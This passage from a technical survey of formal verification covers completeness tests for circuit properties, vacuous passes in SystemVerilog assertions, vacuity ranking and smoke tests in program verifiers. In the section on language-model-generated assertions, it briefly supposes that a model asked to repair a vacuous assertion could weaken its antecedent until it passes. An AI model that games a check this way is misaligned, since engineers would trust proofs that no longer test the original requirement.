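The disadvantage is that the solver may start from a state the circuit can never reach. Kunz's *Formal Verification of Systems-on-Chip* gives the example of a controller that counts to n before acknowledging a request. The tool starts the controller in its idle state with the counter already at 1, so it reports that the acknowledgment can come one step early. In the real design, the counter is always 0 in that state. The engineer can add this fact to the description of the idle state. Bormann's method then requires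 a proof that the counter is 0 at the end of every operation that ends in the idle state, so a mistaken addition would be caught.

### The completeness tests

Separate tests check whether the properties fit together. They use only the properties and any assumptions about the environment, and they replace the circuit's signals with free variables.

The *case split test* checks that, whenever an operation ends, at least one of the operations that may follow applies, whatever the inputs. For the arbiter, WAIT and SERVE cover both possibilities. If the engineer had forgotten WAIT, the test would fail and produce a counterexample in which the arbiter is idle and receives no request.

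Next, the *successor test* checks that the same operation must follow in any two circuits that satisfy the properties and receive the same inputs. Bormann illustrates a possible failure using the example of a controller for a memory chip that stores data in rows. The chip has to open a row before it can be read, so the controller records which row is open. The controller can answer a request for that row immediately, but for any other row it must first close the open one.

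The property for reading from a new row therefore has to state that the controller records the new row's number. Without this, two circuits could record different numbers, and the same request could lead to a quick read in one and a change of row in the other. Bormann argues that simulation would rarely catch an error here. A wrong number usually causes an unnecessary change of row, after which the controller still returns the correct data. The data is wrong only if the next request is for the row whose number the controller recorded by mistake.

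The *determination test* compares two circuits as they perform the same two operations in succession. It checks that their outputs agree and that no step is left uncovered between when one property stops fixing an output and when the next property starts. If SERVE did not fix the grant g at t+2, g would be free for one step after each grant, because the next operation begins at t+2 but fixes g only from t+3.

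Finally, *reset tests* check that both circuits begin with the reset operation and that this operation determines the first outputs. If RESET did not forbid a grant, the two arbiters' outputs could differ at step 0, as in the table above.

Together the tests prove completeness by induction. The two circuits agree after reset. Whenever an operation ends, both circuits start the same next operation and their outputs agree while it runs, so they agree forever. Comparing two whole circuits over unlimited time is computationally hard, but each test involves only one operation and those that may follow it.

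A complete set also makes other properties easier to prove, because the tool can check them against the operations instead of the circuit. For example, P1 follows from the arbiter's three properties because no request is present when WAIT begins, SERVE answers its request one step later, and any request that arrived during the grant would already have its answer.

### Outputs that may stay open

Designers may leave a data signal's value unspecified between transfers so that they can choose whatever value saves power or space. A strict completeness check would report every such case as a gap, so the engineer has to declare these cases. Claessen's analysis lets the engineer do this by annotating the properties.

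In Bormann's method, the engineer states when two circuits must produce the same value on an output. For the memory controller, the write data must match only when the circuits issue a write command. The engineer also states when the inputs must match. The two circuits must receive the same address only while there is a request, so the check fails if the controller's behaviour depends on the address at any other time.

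Declarations can hide a gap if they depend on each other in a circle. In one customer project, a peripheral sent a ready signal to a bus, and the bus sent it straight back as an input. No property described the ready output, but the peripheral still passed the completeness check. The check assumed that the two circuits it was comparing received the same ready input. Because this input was a copy of the ready output, their ready outputs had to agree. The check on the bus, in turn, assumed that the peripheral's properties determined the signal.

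Bormann's solution is to accept assumptions about inputs only if a real circuit could produce those inputs, and only if connecting that circuit to the design would not make a signal depend on itself within a single step.

### Results on processors

The best-documented large case is TriCore2, an Infineon processor for cars with 853 instructions and a six-stage pipeline that can execute several instructions at once. According to Kunz, engineers wrote one or more properties for every instruction. The tool checked 99.9% of the properties in under two minutes each, and the whole suite took 40 hours on one machine. One person could verify about 2,000 lines of circuit code a month. Kunz says the work found bugs that are hard or impossible to find with conventional techniques, but does not say how many.

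Bormann lists about 40 kinds of circuit that engineers verified with this method or less mature versions of it, including a network processor and a floating-point processor. Almost all worked correctly once manufactured. In the few projects where the verification missed an error, Bormann blames mistakes in applying the method, such as assumptions that excluded too many inputs or inaccurate descriptions of the expected outputs.

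Both accounts come from people close to the method, since Kunz also supported Bormann's doctoral work. The results show that the method can handle industrial processors, but they are weaker evidence that it finds more errors than simulation with the same budget.

Baranowski and Trunzer, in *Complete Formal Verification of a Family of Automotive DSPs*, describe its use at Bosch on a family of signal processors with many variants. Maintaining a complete set of properties for each variant is difficult, so they wrote a semi-formal specification from which a tool generates the properties. OneSpin's *GapFree Processor Verification* recounts a talk at a OneSpin users' meeting by Keerthi Devarajegowda, who applied formal verification at Infineon to a processor based on RISC-V, an open standard for instruction sets.

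### What completeness costs

In the slides for a talk also called *Complete Functional Verification*, Bormann estimates that an expert can verify 2,000 to 4,000 lines of circuit code per month, and that becoming an expert may take two years. The largest module in the thesis had well over 100,000 lines. At the faster rate, verifying it would take one expert more than two years.

The engineer spends much of this time understanding the circuit, because operation properties describe its behaviour step by step and refer to its internal states. The properties also need revision when the design changes. If a new version of the arbiter took two steps to answer a request, P1 would still hold, but SERVE would fail and the engineer would have to rewrite it. Bormann says that small changes usually take little work, while a completely new implementation can take a lot.

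For processors, ready-made properties can reduce the work, because the instruction set already specifies what each instruction should do. The OneSpin slides *A Methodology to Verify Functionality, Security, and Trust for RISC-V Cores* describe a product with built-in properties for the RISC-V instructions. The product automatically extracts information about the design, and the company claims it can prove that the properties leave no gaps.

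### Complete sets that are wrong

A complete set of properties allows only one behaviour, which may be the wrong one. Suppose an engineer mixed up the two cases and wrote G(r → X ¬g) and G(¬r → X g), along with ¬g for the first step. This set is also complete, but the arbiter it describes grants the bus only when nobody has asked for it.

The risk is greater when engineers write the properties while reading the circuit code, because they may copy the designer's mistake into the specification. Bormann acknowledges this concern but says such mistakes very rarely go undetected in practice. Someone still has to compare the properties with what the circuit is supposed to do, and Bormann recommends reviews for this.

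An assumption that rules out every request makes P1 hold vacuously and also undermines the completeness check. RESET and WAIT then form a complete set, because the case split test does not require SERVE. To detect the mistake, engineers need to check the assumption itself, for example by monitoring it while they simulate the whole system.

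## Vacuous passes and cover properties in hardware assertion tools

A complete set of properties takes an expert months to write, so many projects check a list of individual assertions instead. Engineers usually write these in SystemVerilog Assertions (SVA), which is part of SystemVerilog, a standard language for describing and testing circuits. SemiWiki, an industry news site, reports that 72% of the chip designs in a 2022 survey used SVA. The same assertion works in a simulator, which checks it on the test inputs, and in a formal tool, which tries to prove it for all inputs.

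### Evaluation attempts

The requirement that a grant comes one step after every request looks like this:

```
assert property (@(posedge clk) r |=> g);
```

The part in the inner brackets makes the tool read the signals at each rising edge of the clock, called a tick. ASIC World, a tutorial site, calls the left side of the arrow the antecedent and the right side the consequent. With `|=>`, the tool checks the consequent one tick after the antecedent matches. With `|->`, it checks from the tick when the match ends, so `r |-> g` requires a grant in the same tick as the request. P1, which sets no deadline, would be written `r |-> s_eventually g`.

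The tool starts a new *evaluation attempt* at every tick. In the 2023 edition of the standard, which SystemVerilog.us quotes, an attempt to evaluate a sequence is a search for a match that begins at a particular tick. It continues until the tool finds a match or can rule one out. Attempts can therefore overlap, as in these five ticks of `r |=> g`:

| Tick | r | g | Attempt that starts here | Tick at which the result is known |
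|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | Vacuous | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | Pass | 3 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | Vacuous | 3 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | Fail | 5 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | Vacuous | 5 |

The standard has a clause on nonvacuous evaluations, which YosysHQ, a developer of open-source verification tools, lists as 16.14.8. An attempt at an implication is nonvacuous if the antecedent matches and the resulting evaluation of the consequent is also nonvacuous. Evaluating a plain signal such as g is always nonvacuous, so the attempts at ticks 2 and 4 are nonvacuous. The second condition matters when the consequent contains another implication. For `r |=> (g |=> d)`, an attempt is vacuous if r matches but g is false one tick later.

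This definition applies to single attempts. In an arbiter that is often idle, most attempts should be vacuous. The problem described in earlier sections arises when *every* attempt on every trace is vacuous.

The position of the arrow determines which mistakes the assertion can catch. Suppose a requester must hold its request for two ticks before it gets a grant. An engineer could write this as either `r |=> r ##1 g` or `r ##1 r |=> g`, where `##1` means "one tick later". If the requester drops its request after one tick, the first version fails, but the second passes vacuously because its antecedent never matches.

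### What simulators count

An engineer can give an assertion a statement to run whenever an attempt passes, such as one that prints a message. If vacuous passes trigger it too, the five ticks above will print four messages, only one of them about a grant. In *Using property expression*, a thread on the Verification Academy forum, one participant says that under the standard a vacuous pass should trigger the statement. According to the participants, the open-source simulator Verilator and one other tool follow this rule, while three others do not by default. SystemVerilog's `$assertvacuousoff` command switches these statements off for vacuous passes.

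According to *Conditional Statement in Assertion Property*, another thread on the forum, tools usually either do not collect vacuous passes or list them separately. An engineer who looks only at the number of failures will see zero for an assertion that the tests never exercised. The usual remedy is a *cover property*, which asks the tool to record when a situation occurs:

```
cover property (@(posedge clk) r);
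```

On the five ticks above, this cover succeeds twice. If the count is still zero after all the tests, no test has sent a request, which is weak vacuity.

A reset can also leave assertions unchecked. Engineers often add `disable iff (rst)`, which cancels any attempt during which the reset signal is on. A canceled attempt is neither a pass nor a failure, so if a wiring mistake leaves the reset on permanently, the simulator never reports a failure.

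### Unreachable antecedents in formal tools

Formal tools can add these covers automatically. *Verify the Verifier* (2026) describes a system in which JasperGold, a formal tool from Cadence, checks a cover on the antecedent of each assertion. To check a cover, a formal tool searches all traces that the environment assumptions allow. It either produces a trace that reaches the covered situation, proves that no trace can, or runs out of time. If the tool proves that the antecedent is unreachable, the assertion has an antecedent failure.

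In 2017, Siemens' *Formal Tech Tip* described three causes of vacuous proofs. One is an antecedent that contradicts itself, typically by requiring a signal and its opposite at the same time. This is easy to miss when a signal passes through a lot of logic and changes its name between parts of a chip.

The design may also be unable to do what the antecedent describes. In an example from Siemens, an engineer writes properties for a traffic light that goes from red straight to green, but the design is a European controller that shows yellow in between. Any antecedent that requires green immediately after red is therefore unreachable. Whether the design or the specification is wrong depends on where the light will be used. Dead logic is another cause. In the damaged arbiter, the states for requests and grants still exist, but no transition leads to them.

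The remaining cause is an input constraint, written in SVA with `assume`, that excludes the situation. To tell the causes apart, Siemens recommends temporarily removing every `assume` statement and rerunning the tool. Any assertion that is still vacuous has a faulty antecedent or does not match the design. The engineer fixes these assertions or the design, then restores the constraints. If more assertions become vacuous, the constraints are the likely cause.

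A large project can have hundreds of constraints, and Siemens refers to a method by Anshul Jain of Oski Technology for finding the one that makes an assertion vacuous. The engineer repeatedly divides the constraints and checks which part still causes the vacuity. Finding one constraint among 1,000 this way takes at most 15 runs.

### How one constraint affects many assertions

Suppose the arbiter's requests come from outside and its reset signal `rst_n` is 0 during reset and 1 in normal operation. No requests arrive during reset, so the engineer means to write the constraint `!rst_n |-> !r`. Leaving out the first exclamation mark gives:

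```
assume property (@(posedge clk) rst_n |-> !r);
```

This forbids every request in normal operation. With all assertions switched off during reset, the tool now proves each of the following:

- `r |=> g`: a grant follows every request one tick later.
- `g |-> $past(r)`: every grant follows a request in the previous tick.
- `r |=> !g`: no grant ever follows a request one tick later.

The first and third assertions pass because r never occurs. The second passes because this arbiter grants only after a request, so g never occurs either. In a real bus design, hundreds of assertions could depend on a request in the same way and all pass at once. The antecedent covers reveal the mistake, and the fact that they all depend on r suggests where to look. If the constraints contradicted each other, no trace would satisfy them and every assertion would pass.

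Engineers can also catch this mistake in simulation, because simulators check `assume` statements. The constraint would fail the first time a test sent a request.

A constraint that excludes only some legal inputs is harder to detect. For example, the assumption `r |=> !r` forbids requests in two consecutive ticks. Single requests can still occur, so the antecedent of `r |=> g` is reachable and the automatic cover succeeds. If real requesters send consecutive requests, the proof does not apply to them. An engineer has to think of this case and write a cover for it, such as `r ##1 r`, which the tool would report as unreachable.

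### Why a reachable antecedent is not enough

An antecedent cover performs only part of the vacuity test described earlier. For `r |=> g`, it checks whether r can occur, which is equivalent to replacing g with false. The full test also replaces r with true.

If the grant wire is stuck at 1, the assertion passes the antecedent check but fails the full vacuity test. Requests arrive, so the cover property succeeds, and every request gets its grant, so the assertion holds. Under the SystemVerilog standard, the attempts that begin with a request are also nonvacuous. But `1 |=> g`, which requires a grant at every tick after the first, holds too, so the request has no effect on the result.

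If a formal tool checks only antecedents, the engineer can temporarily assert `1 |=> g`, which should fail in a working arbiter.

Antecedent covers also depend on how the engineer writes the assertion. `r |-> g` and `!r || g` state the same requirement, but the second has no arrow, so a tool that looks for antecedents finds nothing to cover. Under the standard, every attempt at the second version is nonvacuous, even if no request ever arrives. The substitution test gives the same result for both versions. It would also work for `!(r && g)`, "a request and a grant never occur together", which engineers naturally write without an arrow.

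### Covers within a time limit

On large designs, a formal tool may be unable to complete a proof and have to use bounded model checking instead. If the tool finds a trace for a cover property within the bound, the trace shows that the situation is possible under the constraints, but failing to find one does not show that the situation is unreachable, because it may occur after the bound.

Suppose the only device on the bus is a timer that sends its first request at tick 1,000. If the tool searches 200 ticks, it finds no violation of `r |=> g` and no trace for the cover of r. None of the traces it searched contains a request, so the bounded result for the assertion is vacuous. Once the tool finds a trace for the cover at tick 1,000, the engineer knows that the search for violations must extend to at least tick 1,001.

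The tool can also prove an assertion but run out of time on its cover property. The assertion is then true, but the engineer does not know whether it is vacuous. Simulation sometimes helps, because any test that sends a legal request shows that the antecedent is reachable.

### Coverage measures and how many teams use them

Before sign-off, the decision that a design is ready to manufacture, engineers also look at coverage for the whole set of assertions. Ankireddy, Paria and colleagues (2025), in *LASA*, describe three measures in JasperGold:

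- **Stimuli coverage** measures how much of the circuit code the allowed inputs can exercise, along with any situations the user has listed. The mistaken reset constraint would lower it, because the code that handles requests could no longer run.
- **Checker coverage** measures how much of the design the assertions check. One version counts the *cone of influence*, which is all the logic that can affect the signals in an assertion. A stricter version counts the *proof core*, the parts that the proof needed.
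- **Formal coverage** combines the other two.

The cone of influence can be much larger than the proof core. Suppose an arbiter alternates between two requesters by remembering which one it served last. This memory affects the grants, so it is in the cone of influence of the assertion "there are never two grants at once". But if the arbiter's final stage always blocks a second grant, the proof may not need the memory. In that case, the proof would succeed even if the memory contained an error.

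Ankireddy and colleagues report results for eight designs. On average, the cone of influence covered 93% of a design and the proof core covered 83%. For an encryption circuit, the figures were 99% and 84%. Their system kept adding assertions while coverage was below 80%, and four of the eight designs ended with a proof core between 80% and 82%. These figures therefore probably reflect the chosen threshold more than how well the assertions describe the designs.

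Siemens's Questa PropCheck also uses coverage to diagnose vacuity. According to Siemens, the tool's coverage report for a vacuous assertion shows which logic and assumptions made it vacuous, so the engineer does not have to search through the constraints.

A survey by Siemens EDA and Wilson Research Group is the main source on how many teams use such tools. SemiWiki reports that in the 2022 edition, 35% of chip designs used formal property checking and 32% used automatic formal checks. Since 72% used SVA, at least 37% had SVA assertions but no formal property checking, and therefore no tool that could prove an antecedent unreachable. According to another SemiWiki article, about half of reported formal use is of ready-made applications, which come with their own checks.

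Siemens EDA's *2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) had 604 participants, 320 working on manufactured chips and 284 on programmable ones. In 2024, the survey changed how it recruits participants, and Siemens EDA's *Functional Verification Study Survey Methodology Evolution* (2026) advises caution in comparing exact values from before and after the change. The 2026 survey was the first to measure the use of AI, which it defined broadly to include older machine-learning methods. Siemens EDA's *AI in Functional Verification* (2026) reports that 82.8% of participants used AI beyond pilot projects, but only 9.0% described it as broadly integrated into their verification work.

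### Assertions written by language models

Language models can write assertions from a design document or circuit code much faster than engineers can review them. The number of assertions is a poor measure of their value. *Spec2Assertion* (2025) compares its method with two others and counts the trivial assertions. AssertLLM, which uses language models, produced many simple factual checks that other software could perform. GoldMine, which derives assertions from simulation traces, produced 900 for a design with 420 lines of code, partly because it writes a separate assertion for each bit of a signal. A trivial assertion is not necessarily vacuous. For example, a duplicate of `r |=> g` adds nothing to the specification, but its request and its grant can both affect whether it holds.

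Ankireddy and colleagues do report figures on vacuity. They used GPT-4o to write security properties for the eight designs and translate them into SVA. Added up over the designs, the results were:

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Properties generated | 450 |
| Judged relevant and correct | 377 |
| Left after the vacuity filter | 357 |
| Correct SVA assertions | 348 |

The filter removed 20 of the 377 correct properties, or 5%. This is far below IBM's 20%, but the 5% comes from a language model rather than a formal tool. The filter is a prompt that gives the model nine theorems about vacuity, mostly from Kupferman and Vardi, and asks it to classify each property. Most of the theorems are about how much computation a check needs, which does not help classify a particular property. One describes the substitution test, but using it requires a model checker.

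One of the properties treated as vacuous requires that if a counter is greater than 1, it goes down by one at the next tick. Ankireddy and colleagues call this potentially vacuous because the counter might be stuck at 0 or 1. That depends on the design, and a cover property for "the counter is greater than 1" would check it. Without such a check, the filter may have discarded useful properties and kept vacuous ones.

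The same system found five bugs in a deliberately flawed version of OpenTitan, an open-source security chip. These results do not depend on the filter, since an implication can fail only if its antecedent occurs.

*LLM Assisted Verification Assertion Generation* (2026) proposes using a formal tool's count of vacuous proofs, alongside coverage, to measure assertion quality. It attributes vacuity to antecedents that never occur, excessive constraints and mismatched signal names. The vacuous assertions would go back to a language model for repair. This could fix a wrong signal name, but a model told only that an assertion is vacuous could also weaken the antecedent until the assertion passes, so an engineer should compare the repaired version with the original requirement.

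*Closing the Loop on LLM-Generated RTL Assertions with Quality-Aware Formal Verification* (2026) adds mutation testing, using open-source tools. Its method rejects assertions that are vacuous or that cannot distinguish the circuit from faulty versions of it. Both checks are needed because a vacuous assertion can still fail on a mutant, as with P1 in the damaged arbiter.

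## False alarms and missed errors

Someone has to examine every vacuous pass that a tool reports, which is only worthwhile if enough of them matter. In 1997, the IBM researchers wrote that vacuous passes always point to a real problem. *Finding Environment Guarantees* (Chechik, Gheorghiu and Gurfinkel, 2007) argued that vacuity checks had begun to produce false positives because the checks had changed. IBM's properties consisted of a stimulus from the environment and an expected response from the system, and the tool replaced only the response. A vacuous pass therefore meant that the system never had to respond, which is usually a mistake. Later methods replace any part of any formula, so they also report properties that are correct but could be simpler.

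According to Ben-David and Kupferman's *A Framework for Ranking Vacuity Results* (2013), designers objected to vacuity reports so often that some tools now show only certain kinds, to keep users from losing patience. Their source is a personal communication about experience at IBM Haifa, the laboratory behind the original claim.

### When a vacuous pass is intended

Companies often apply one list of general properties to many systems. For traffic lights, the list might include G(car → F green), which means that whenever a car arrives, the light eventually turns green. Lights that change on a timer, whether or not a car is waiting, satisfy the stronger property G F green, so a full vacuity check reports that the car makes no difference. The report is correct, but the list should keep the weaker property because it must also suit lights that respond to cars. Similarly, if a company sells an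 arbiter with the second of its two ports disabled, every property about requests on that port holds vacuously.

Defensive properties are another case. Storing the arbiter's three states takes two bits of memory, which leaves one of the four possible bit patterns unused. An engineer might add logic that returns the arbiter to idle if this pattern appears, along with the property G(u → X idle), where u means that the memory holds the unused pattern. In a correct design u is never true, so the property is vacuous, as the engineer intends. It is still worth keeping in case a later change makes the pattern reachable.

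Engineers may also keep a redundant property because it is easy to read. G F g makes P1 redundant, but P1 expresses what a bus user is entitled to, and readers of the specification will look for it.

Chechik and colleagues use the term "property overengineering" for properties that are weaker than they need to be because they include an unnecessary condition. They explain that engineers often leave such properties alone because properties are hard to get right and, once everyone involved has approved them, stay fixed for the whole project and even from one release to the next. Reports about unnecessary conditions then only distract from real problems. Ben-David and Kupferman add that if too many reports are false alarms, users may ignore all of them, including those that matter.

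### Temporal antecedent failure

One response is to report fewer kinds of vacuity. Ben-David and colleagues define *temporal antecedent failure*, which extends antecedent failure from a single condition to a sequence of events. In this kind of vacuity, the property holds, but the model never completes the sequence that would test it.

For example, G((r · g) triggers d) requires data one step after any grant that comes one step after a request. An automaton for this property follows each trace through four stages:

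1. Wait for a request.
2. After a request, look for a grant at the next step.
3. After the grant, look for data at the next step.
4. If there is no data, report a violation.

The property holds if no trace reaches stage 4. If no trace reaches stage 3 either, there is temporal antecedent failure. This happens in the earlier arbiter that always takes two steps to answer. Ben-David and colleagues also compute the reason for the vacuity, which they call a *vacuity explanation*.

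The tool can get this information from the automaton it already built for the original property. In the experiments, finding the vacuity and its reasons added negligible running time.

The narrower check does not report the timer-driven traffic light, because cars do arrive and the light has to turn green for them. But like an antecedent cover, it misses a grant wire stuck at 1.

Like IBM, Ben-David and colleagues rely on practical experience when they claim that this kind of vacuity always indicates a problem in the model, the environment or the property. The defensive property G(u → X idle) is a counterexample, since its antecedent never occurs and nothing is wrong. Ben-David and Kupferman point out that an earlier version of this work, which Ben-David co-wrote, gave no formal justification for the claim.

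### Ranking reports by probability

Ben-David and Kupferman rank vacuity reports instead of hiding them. They calculate the probability that the strengthened property holds on a random trace, where a coin toss decides the value of every signal at every step. A report ranks high if this probability is low, because the system then satisfies a property that would rarely hold by chance.

For example, P1's strengthened version G ¬r has probability 0, because a random trace will eventually contain a request, while its other strengthened version, G F g, has probability 1, because random grants never stop coming. An engineer with time for only one report should therefore look at G ¬r. Ben-David and Kupferman still see value in the G F g report, because it may reveal a regularity in the system that the designer did not know about.

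This version of the ranking is too coarse for most properties. Any formula that begins with G has probability 0 or 1, since a condition that can fail at random will eventually do so. Ben-David and Kupferman say that the vast majority of properties in practice have this form. They therefore remove the outer G and measure how far the replacement lowers the probability of what remains:

| Condition without G | After the replacement | Probability before | Probability after | Drop |
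|---|---|---|---|---|
| r → F g | ¬r | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| r → F g | F g | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| r → X g | ¬r | 3/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| r → X g | X g | 3/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |

The value is 3/4 because r → X g fails only when there is a request now and no grant at the next step, which happens a quarter of the time. A missing request in P1 ranks first, and the unnecessary condition in P1 ranks last.

Calculating these probabilities exactly is PSPACE-complete, so Ben-David and Kupferman also give an estimate that takes time proportional to the length of the formula. It starts with 1/2 for each signal and works upward. For "a and b", it multiplies the two probabilities. For "a until b", with estimates A and B for the two parts, it uses

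**B / (1 − (1 − B) · A)**

This follows because "until" requires either that b is true now, or that b is false, a is true, and the same formula holds at the next step. For w U g, the result is 2/3.

The estimate treats the parts of a formula as independent, so it can be wrong when they share a signal. It gives p ∨ ¬p a probability of 3/4 instead of 1, so G(p ∨ ¬p) gets 0 instead of 1. Ben-David and Kupferman welcome this error because it moves a report about a strange formula to the top of the list. They consider errors in the other direction, which can hide a real problem, to be rare.

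The argument for the ranking relies on worked examples that match the researchers' intuition and includes no data on which reports engineers found useful. Coin tosses are also a questionable model of real signals. An error signal should be rare, but under this model G ¬u has probability 0, like G ¬r, so the harmless report about the defensive property ranks high.

A serious fault can also rank low. Suppose an arbiter has four grant lines and must answer every request on at least one of them: G(r → X(g1 ∨ g2 ∨ g3 ∨ g4)). If the fourth line is broken, the device on it never gets the bus. But if the other lines still answer every request, the property holds even with g4 replaced by false. The drop is only 1/32, because removing one of many ways to satisfy the condition makes little difference to a random trace. The report of this fault therefore ranks below all but one of the examples in the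 table.

### Vacuity caused by the environment

Chechik and colleagues instead separate reports by cause. They divide the model into the component that engineers want to verify and the environment around it. An *environment guarantee* is a property whose truth depends on the environment alone, so it would still hold if any other component replaced the real one. They argue that an environment guarantee always indicates a problem, because the engineers wanted to learn something about the component.

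The test takes one extra run for properties that use only the path quantifier A. The tool removes the component's rules and lets its signals change freely. The freed component can do anything the real one could, so a property that still holds does not depend on the component. Properties that use E need a logic with four truth values. Every guarantee that method reports is real, but it can miss some.

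They tried the test on a model of TCAS II, which warns pilots of possible collisions and recommends whether to climb or descend. The component was the aircraft carrying the system, and the environment was another aircraft nearby. Three of the four properties they report were environment guarantees. One was that the system never switches directly from advising a faster climb to advising a faster descent. This held whatever the system did, because the modellers had removed much of the logic that chooses the manoeuvre. Another held because its antecedent could not occur, which revealed an assumption about how the two aircraft interact.

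The fourth property did depend on the component. An ordinary vacuity check reported that the property's "if" part was unnecessary, which Chechik and colleagues considered potentially misleading. Checking each property took 21 to 41 seconds on the full model and 4 to 6 seconds on the environment alone, so they suggest running the environment test before the main verification.

Ben-David and Kupferman agree that these cases count as vacuity but believe the condition misses other real cases. For example, if a broken wire inside the arbiter stops every request, P1 holds because of the component, so the environment test reports nothing.

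### Planting faults in the arbiter

False alarms waste time, but errors that raise no alarm can end up in the finished circuit. To see which errors these are, we start with a correct arbiter and change one thing at a time. The arbiter is the original three-state model, and its specification is the complete set from earlier, with each property named: START is ¬g, ANSWER is G(r → X g) and QUIET is G(¬r → X ¬g).

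All three hold, and none of the checks reports a problem. Switching g in s0 violates START, switching it in s1 violates QUIET, and switching it in s2 violates ANSWER, so coverage is 3 of 3.

Now consider five separate changes. The first four are faults, and the fifth is intentional:

1. The request line is stuck at zero, so the arbiter never leaves s0.
2. The engineer writes "eventually" instead of "next" in ANSWER, which turns it into P1.
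3. The engineer forgets QUIET.
4. The users wanted a lock signal that lets a device keep the bus for several steps, but neither the circuit nor the specification includes one.
5. The engineer adds the defensive property G(u → X idle).

The table shows which checks report something. Witness inspection means that an engineer asks for an interesting witness for each property and reads it.

| Change | Antecedent covers | Full vacuity | Mutation coverage | Completeness test | Witness inspection |
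|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request stuck at zero | Report | Report | Nothing | Nothing | Report |
| "Eventually" for "next" | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Report | Nothing |
| Forgotten requirement | Nothing | Nothing | Report | Report | Nothing |
| Missing lock | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| Intended unreachable case | False alarm | False alarm | Nothing | Nothing | False alarm |

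When the request r is stuck at zero, the cover for r fails. Replacing g with false in ANSWER gives G ¬r, which holds, so ANSWER is vacuous and has no witness. Mutation coverage is still 100%, because s0 is now the only reachable state and a grant there violates START. The completeness test does not use the circuit, so its result stays the same.

Here P1 says "eventually" where the engineer meant "next". Requests occur in this arbiter, and P1 is not vacuous. Removing the grant from s2 still violates P1, so coverage stays at 3 of 3. The witness shows a grant one step after a request, as the engineer wanted. Only the completeness test finds the mistake, because it includes inputs that the model never produces. Suppose there are requests at steps 1 and 2. One arbiter grants at steps 2 and 3, while another grants only at step 2. The second arbiter satisfies P1 because the grant at step 2 counts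 as an answer to both requests. The properties therefore don't determine whether there is a grant at step 3.

In the forgotten-requirement case, START and ANSWER are not vacuous, and the witness looks right because the circuit is correct. But adding a grant to s1 no longer violates the specification, so coverage falls to 2 of 3. The completeness test also reports a gap, because g is unconstrained after any step without a request.

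No check reports anything when the lock is missing. The properties still determine every grant from the requests, and every change to g still violates a property. The witness shows a request and a grant just as the engineer designed them. An engineer who remembers the lock might notice that no device ever keeps the bus, but nothing in the trace indicates that the lock is missing.

**Intended unreachable case.** The cover for u fails, and the new property has no witness. Replacing idle with false gives G ¬u, which holds. The other results do not change. START, ANSWER and QUIET still determine g, and the completeness test does not require them to determine internal signals such as u and idle. But if the tool mutated the source code instead of g, it could delete the recovery logic without violating any property, and the surviving mutant would be another false alarm.

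### What the checks compare

The first row of the table describes an arbiter that never works and the last describes a sensible precaution, but the rows are identical except for the label "false alarm". The narrower checks do not reliably separate them either. Both are temporal antecedent failures, and both have the same rank, with a drop of 1/4. The environment test distinguishes them only if the request line is stuck outside the arbiter. ANSWER then holds for any circuit, while G(u → X idle) fails for a circuit whose memory can change freely. If the break is inside the arbiter, the test reports neither.

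The two cases look the same because each check only compares formal objects. Antecedent covers and vacuity checks compare a property with a model, mutation coverage compares properties with altered models, and the completeness test compares two sets of outputs that satisfy the same properties. In both rows, a condition never occurs and a property depends on it. The cases differ in what the engineer wanted, which none of the tools takes as input.

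A tool fails to report the missing lock for the same reason. It cannot mutate a signal that does not exist or find a gap in the properties for an undeclared output.

Fisman and colleagues use the term "property assurance" for eliciting specifications that faithfully capture the designer's intent. The checks they list for this also compare formulas with formulas. They include checking whether a formula is satisfiable, whether the assumptions are consistent and whether the assumptions already imply the guarantees.

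In witness inspection, a person who knows what the system is for reviews traces, but the tool can only generate traces of the model as it stands. To find the missing lock, someone has to go back to the users' requests and look for a property that corresponds to each one.

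## Contradictory assumptions and unused code in program verifiers

Proofs about software usually rely on *deductive verification* rather than model checking. The programmer writes a *contract* for each method, which is a named piece of code that other code can call. The contract consists of *preconditions*, which must be true when the method starts, and *postconditions*, which must be true when it ends. A verifier translates the code and its contract into a logical formula, which an automatic solver tries to prove.

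The verifier handles one method at a time. When a method calls another, the verifier checks that the called method's preconditions hold and then assumes its postconditions, without analyzing its code. This keeps each proof small, but a proof can depend on many assumptions written by different people. If two of these assumptions contradict each other, the solver can prove anything.

### Proving anything from a contradiction

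Janota, Grigore and Moskal (2007), in *Reachability Analysis for Annotated Code*, give an example of a method with an impossible contract:

```
requires x > 0
requires x < 0
int badSpec(int x, int y) { return 1/0; }
```

The verifier has to prove that the division is safe whenever x is both greater than 0 and less than 0. No number is both, so the proof succeeds. If we added a postcondition that the method returns 7, or that it returns 8, the verifier would prove that too. This is antecedent failure, with the preconditions as the antecedent.

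The mistake in `badSpec` will probably come to light as soon as someone calls the method, because the caller has to establish both preconditions. A contradiction in a postcondition is more dangerous, because callers assume postconditions. In another of their examples, a library method requires an input i of at least 10 and promises to return a number that equals i and is less than 10. If a program calls it with 11 and then divides by zero, the verifier does the following:

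1. It proves the precondition, 11 ≥ 10.
2. It assumes the postconditions, r = 11 and r < 10.
3. It has to prove that the divisor is not zero, and succeeds because the assumptions contradict each other.

Verifying the library's code would expose the mistake, since no code can return such a number. But programmers often have only the contract. ESC/Java2, the Java checker that Janota and colleagues extended, relies on contracts for the whole standard Java library.

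Some contracts are contradictory only for certain inputs. A post from Dafny (2023), a programming language with a built-in verifier, describes a search method `Find` that promises to return an index strictly between `start` and `end`. Such an index exists if the two are 0 and 5, but not if they are 0 and 1. After a call with 0 and 1, the verifier can prove any claim, including the false claim that the second element of the list [42, 43] is 42.

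### Smoke tests

A *smoke test* looks for such contradictions by trying to prove something that should be unprovable:

1. Choose a point in the program, such as the start of a method or the line after a call.
2. Insert the statement `assert false` there. Any execution that reaches this statement violates it.
3. Run the verifier. The proof can succeed only if the assumptions rule out every execution that reaches the point.
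4. If the proof succeeds, print a warning. Otherwise, remove the statement and try another point.

In the library example, the proof fails just before the call and succeeds just after it, which shows that the call introduced the contradiction.

Janota and colleagues built an equivalent check into ESC/Java2. For each point in the code, the tool uses the solver to check whether any program state can reach it. The tool reuses earlier results to reduce the number of solver calls. If a point is reachable, so is every point that execution must pass through to get there, and if a point is unreachable, so is any code reachable only through it.

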